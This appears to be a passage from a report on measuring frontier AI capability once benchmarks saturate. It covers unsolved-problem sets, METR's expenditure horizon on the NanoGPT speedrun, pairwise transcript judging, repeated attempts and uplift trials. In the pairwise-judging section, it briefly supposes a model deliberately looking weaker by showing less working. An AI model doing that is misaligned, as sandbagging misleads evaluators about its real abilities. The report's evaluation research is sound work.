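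Once someone publishes a solution to a conjecture, later models may learn it in training. Evaluators can drop the solved conjectures and compare all models on the rest, but that leaves 51 of the original 68, and those are probably the harder ones. Each round of solutions therefore worsens the floor effect, where models score too close to zero to tell apart.

Epoch AI's other set of unsolved problems doesn't require formal proofs. For each problem, mathematicians and programmers write a program, called a verifier, that checks proposed answers. Epoch AI sells access to these verifiers, and OpenAI is so far the only buyer. A developer with a verifier can let its model try a very large number of answers. Any answer that passes could still be a real discovery, but readers would need to know the number of attempts to judge the model's ability.

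### Scores without a maximum

Some tasks leave room for improvement for much longer than tests scored as a percentage, which stop at 100. One is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR (2026) argued in April that contests like this are especially useful evidence when the task resembles real AI research and a long record shows how much work people put into it.

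In July, METR (2026) used the speedrun to introduce a measure called the expenditure horizon. An AI agent often makes quick progress on a small budget and then stops finding improvements, while people keep improving steadily. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two achieve the same improvement, and above which people achieve more for the same money.

METR first estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, to cut training time by 1%. It based this on the hours two leading contestants reported for six records and a language model's estimates for all the others. It then gave six agents a version of the training program from March 2026, which already incorporated 78 records, and spent up to $10,000 on each agent over five days.

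GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizon was zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, shortened training by about 1.5%. The agents' contribution was small compared with the roughly $250,000 worth of work that METR estimates people have put into the speedrun.

The apparent gains of the two weakest models came from noise, which is especially likely to mislead when an agent keeps the best of many results. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants. Even if none were faster than the original, the best result would look about three standard errors faster by chance. METR therefore ran each promising solution more than 40 times.

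Some of the real gains were also less useful than they looked. One trick was to stop training as soon as the model first reached the target, which works in the contest but would not help much elsewhere. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes accounting for about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and about half of GPT-5.5's. METR also tried starting from an older record and found that the models had seen later solutions in training.

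The measure depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed cost of human labor changes the expenditure horizon of Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120, and at the lowest assumed cost GPT-5.5 comes out ahead. METR still considers the measure useful as a summary of a whole curve. Comparing the curves themselves seems safer because it requires no assumption about labor costs.

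The expenditure horizon also has a kind of ceiling. The $14,400 in the table is more than METR planned to spend on any run, so it depends on an assumption about what the agent would have achieved with more money. If an agent stays ahead of people at every budget, the two curves never cross and the horizon doesn't exist. METR suggests then measuring the cost of each 1% improvement instead, which could keep falling.

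Nobody has published such a curve for a model that clearly broke from the trend. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that METR did not test Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 1.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Testing it on the speedrun would show whether that gain extended to research work.

### Comparing models directly

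Comparing two models' work directly needs no maximum score, because the result depends only on whose work is better. Pairwise judging of transcripts is the best-tested example. In coding, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* also tested it on six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose full reasoning is hidden. Pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six. It is also cheap, at $55 to $105 for one half-year's models.

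A model that wins every comparison still creates the same difficulty as one that passes every item. With 200 comparisons, ℓ cannot exceed log 201, or about 5.3. If *k* is 2, the method can place a new model at most 2.7 units above the reference model it was compared with. Stronger reference models raise this limit, and the study found that removing the strong ones did much more harm than removing the weak ones. But when a new model far exceeds expectations, no reference model is close to it.

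Judges can also mistake a good impression for ability. In one example from the study, two models correctly answered a question about quantum mechanics, one briefly and the other with a longer derivation that contained a false statement. The judge missed the mistake and preferred the longer answer whichever came first. That answer happened to come from the stronger model, but a developer could exploit the preference by training a model to show more working, and a model could deliberately look weaker by showing less.

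More comparisons don't reliably correct such errors. In one period, pairwise judging in mathematics became less accurate as the judge saw more items, probably because the same bias affected every comparison.

### Results across budgets and repeated attempts

Many evaluations give each model one attempt within one budget. *The Capability Frontier* estimates how much capability this misses, using 21 models and 16 benchmarks. Different models solve different items, so a well-chosen combination can beat the best single model at the same cost. Combining models cut the error rate by 54% on average, and combining them with repeated runs cut it by 82%. The method corrects for the luck of picking the best of several noisy results.

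If the best single model on a benchmark scores 90%, an 82% cut in errors would raise the score to 98.2%. The higher score gives a better idea of what users could achieve, but it uses up most of the benchmark's remaining headroom. Evaluators who improve elicitation without also raising the test's ceiling may therefore saturate their tests sooner. Repeated attempts are most useful when someone can tell which answer is right, as in programming or formal mathematics.

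Astra's additional attempts at the Erdős conjectures show why the budget should appear beside the score. Epoch AI gave the model more money and let it try most problems several times. It resolved five conjectures instead of two:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
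| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra resolved the two original conjectures every time, always for less than $300. Each success on the other three cost more than $300, so the official limit, rather than bad luck, probably kept Astra from resolving them in the benchmark run. But more money did not help with most of the other 63, on which Astra failed in all 172 attempts. Altogether the attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Because Epoch AI also varied the agent's set-up, these results don't cleanly isolate the effect of spending.

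METR's speedrun data come closer to a trial of such a design. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 soon stopped improving, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept improving as their spending rose into the thousands of dollars. A test limited to a small budget would have missed much of the difference between these generations.

Reporting costs also helps answer the worry that models are improving only because users spend more on them. Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as models improved. On these figures, an evaluator could spend about 30 times as much before the model became as expensive as a person. A test that stops far below that point may set the upper bound too low. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a modest step towards higher spending on its unsolved problems,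 with four runs per problem and an output limit of one million tokens for each.

### Trials of people working with AI

An uplift trial measures how much AI helps people, which none of these designs does and which can matter more than what AI does alone. The trial randomly assigns people or tasks to a group with AI or a group without it, then compares the results. If the outcome is speed, the benefit has no fixed maximum, since a model could make people two, five or 20 times as fast.

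Results from such trials can contradict expectations. METR cites its 2025 experiment with software developers as evidence that people can perform worse with AI than without it. METR would like to run a similar trial of AI research but thinks the effect would be very hard to estimate accurately.

Speed gains are hard to measure partly because tasks vary so much in length. If completion times typically differ by a factor of 2.7, detecting a 20% gain in speed by the usual statistical standards takes about 470 tasks in each group, while detecting a doubling takes about 33. Trials should therefore need fewer tasks as AI becomes more helpful.

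Trials that compare developers' work with and without AI may become harder to organise as AI becomes more useful. If developers avoid submitting tasks that they might have to do without AI, the trial leaves out the tasks on which AI helps most and underestimates its benefit. Paying developers to accept either condition would reduce this bias but make the trial more expensive.

Trials also take a long time. The one randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology used models from mid-2025, so it can't set an upper bound on how much later models would help. A trial that records only whether people finish a difficult procedure may also have a floor effect, because if nearly everyone fails, the result won't show whether the model helped them get further. Recording how far each person gets would preserve more information.

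### How the designs compare

The ratings in this table are rough judgements. "Departure" refers to models that broke from the earlier trajectory.

| Design | Headroom | Cost | Delay | Exposure to cheating | Closeness to real work | Tested on a departure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer human-timed tasks | One doubling for each doubling of task length | Very high | Months | Moderate | Moderate | Only indirectly |
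| Adaptive choice of existing items | None beyond the hardest items | Very low | Very short | Moderate | Same as the items | No |
| New items generated for each model | Some | Low | Short | Moderate | Low | No |
| Unsolved problems | Large, but shrinks as solutions appear | About $20,000 per model | Days | Low until solutions appear | High in mathematics | No |
| Expenditure horizon | Large, until agents beat people at every budget | About $10,000 per run | Days | High | Fairly high for AI research | No |
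| Pairwise judging of transcripts | Some, with recent reference models | About $100 | Very short | High | Same as the items | Yes, and it failed |
| Several budgets and attempts | None added to the test | Several times that of one run | Short | Same as the test | Higher than one attempt | No |
| Uplift trials | Large for speed | High | Months | Low | High | No |

METR's time horizons showed the faster growth after 2024, which is an indirect test of human-timed tasks. This is weaker evidence than a controlled test with a known answer, because no independent measurement showed how large the change should have been.

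Researchers could fill some of the gaps in the last column using the five reasoning models that pairwise judging underestimated, all of which are openly available. They could give these models an adaptive test calibrated only on models from 2024, as well as new items generated by a program, and check the scores against the models' results on harder mathematics problems.
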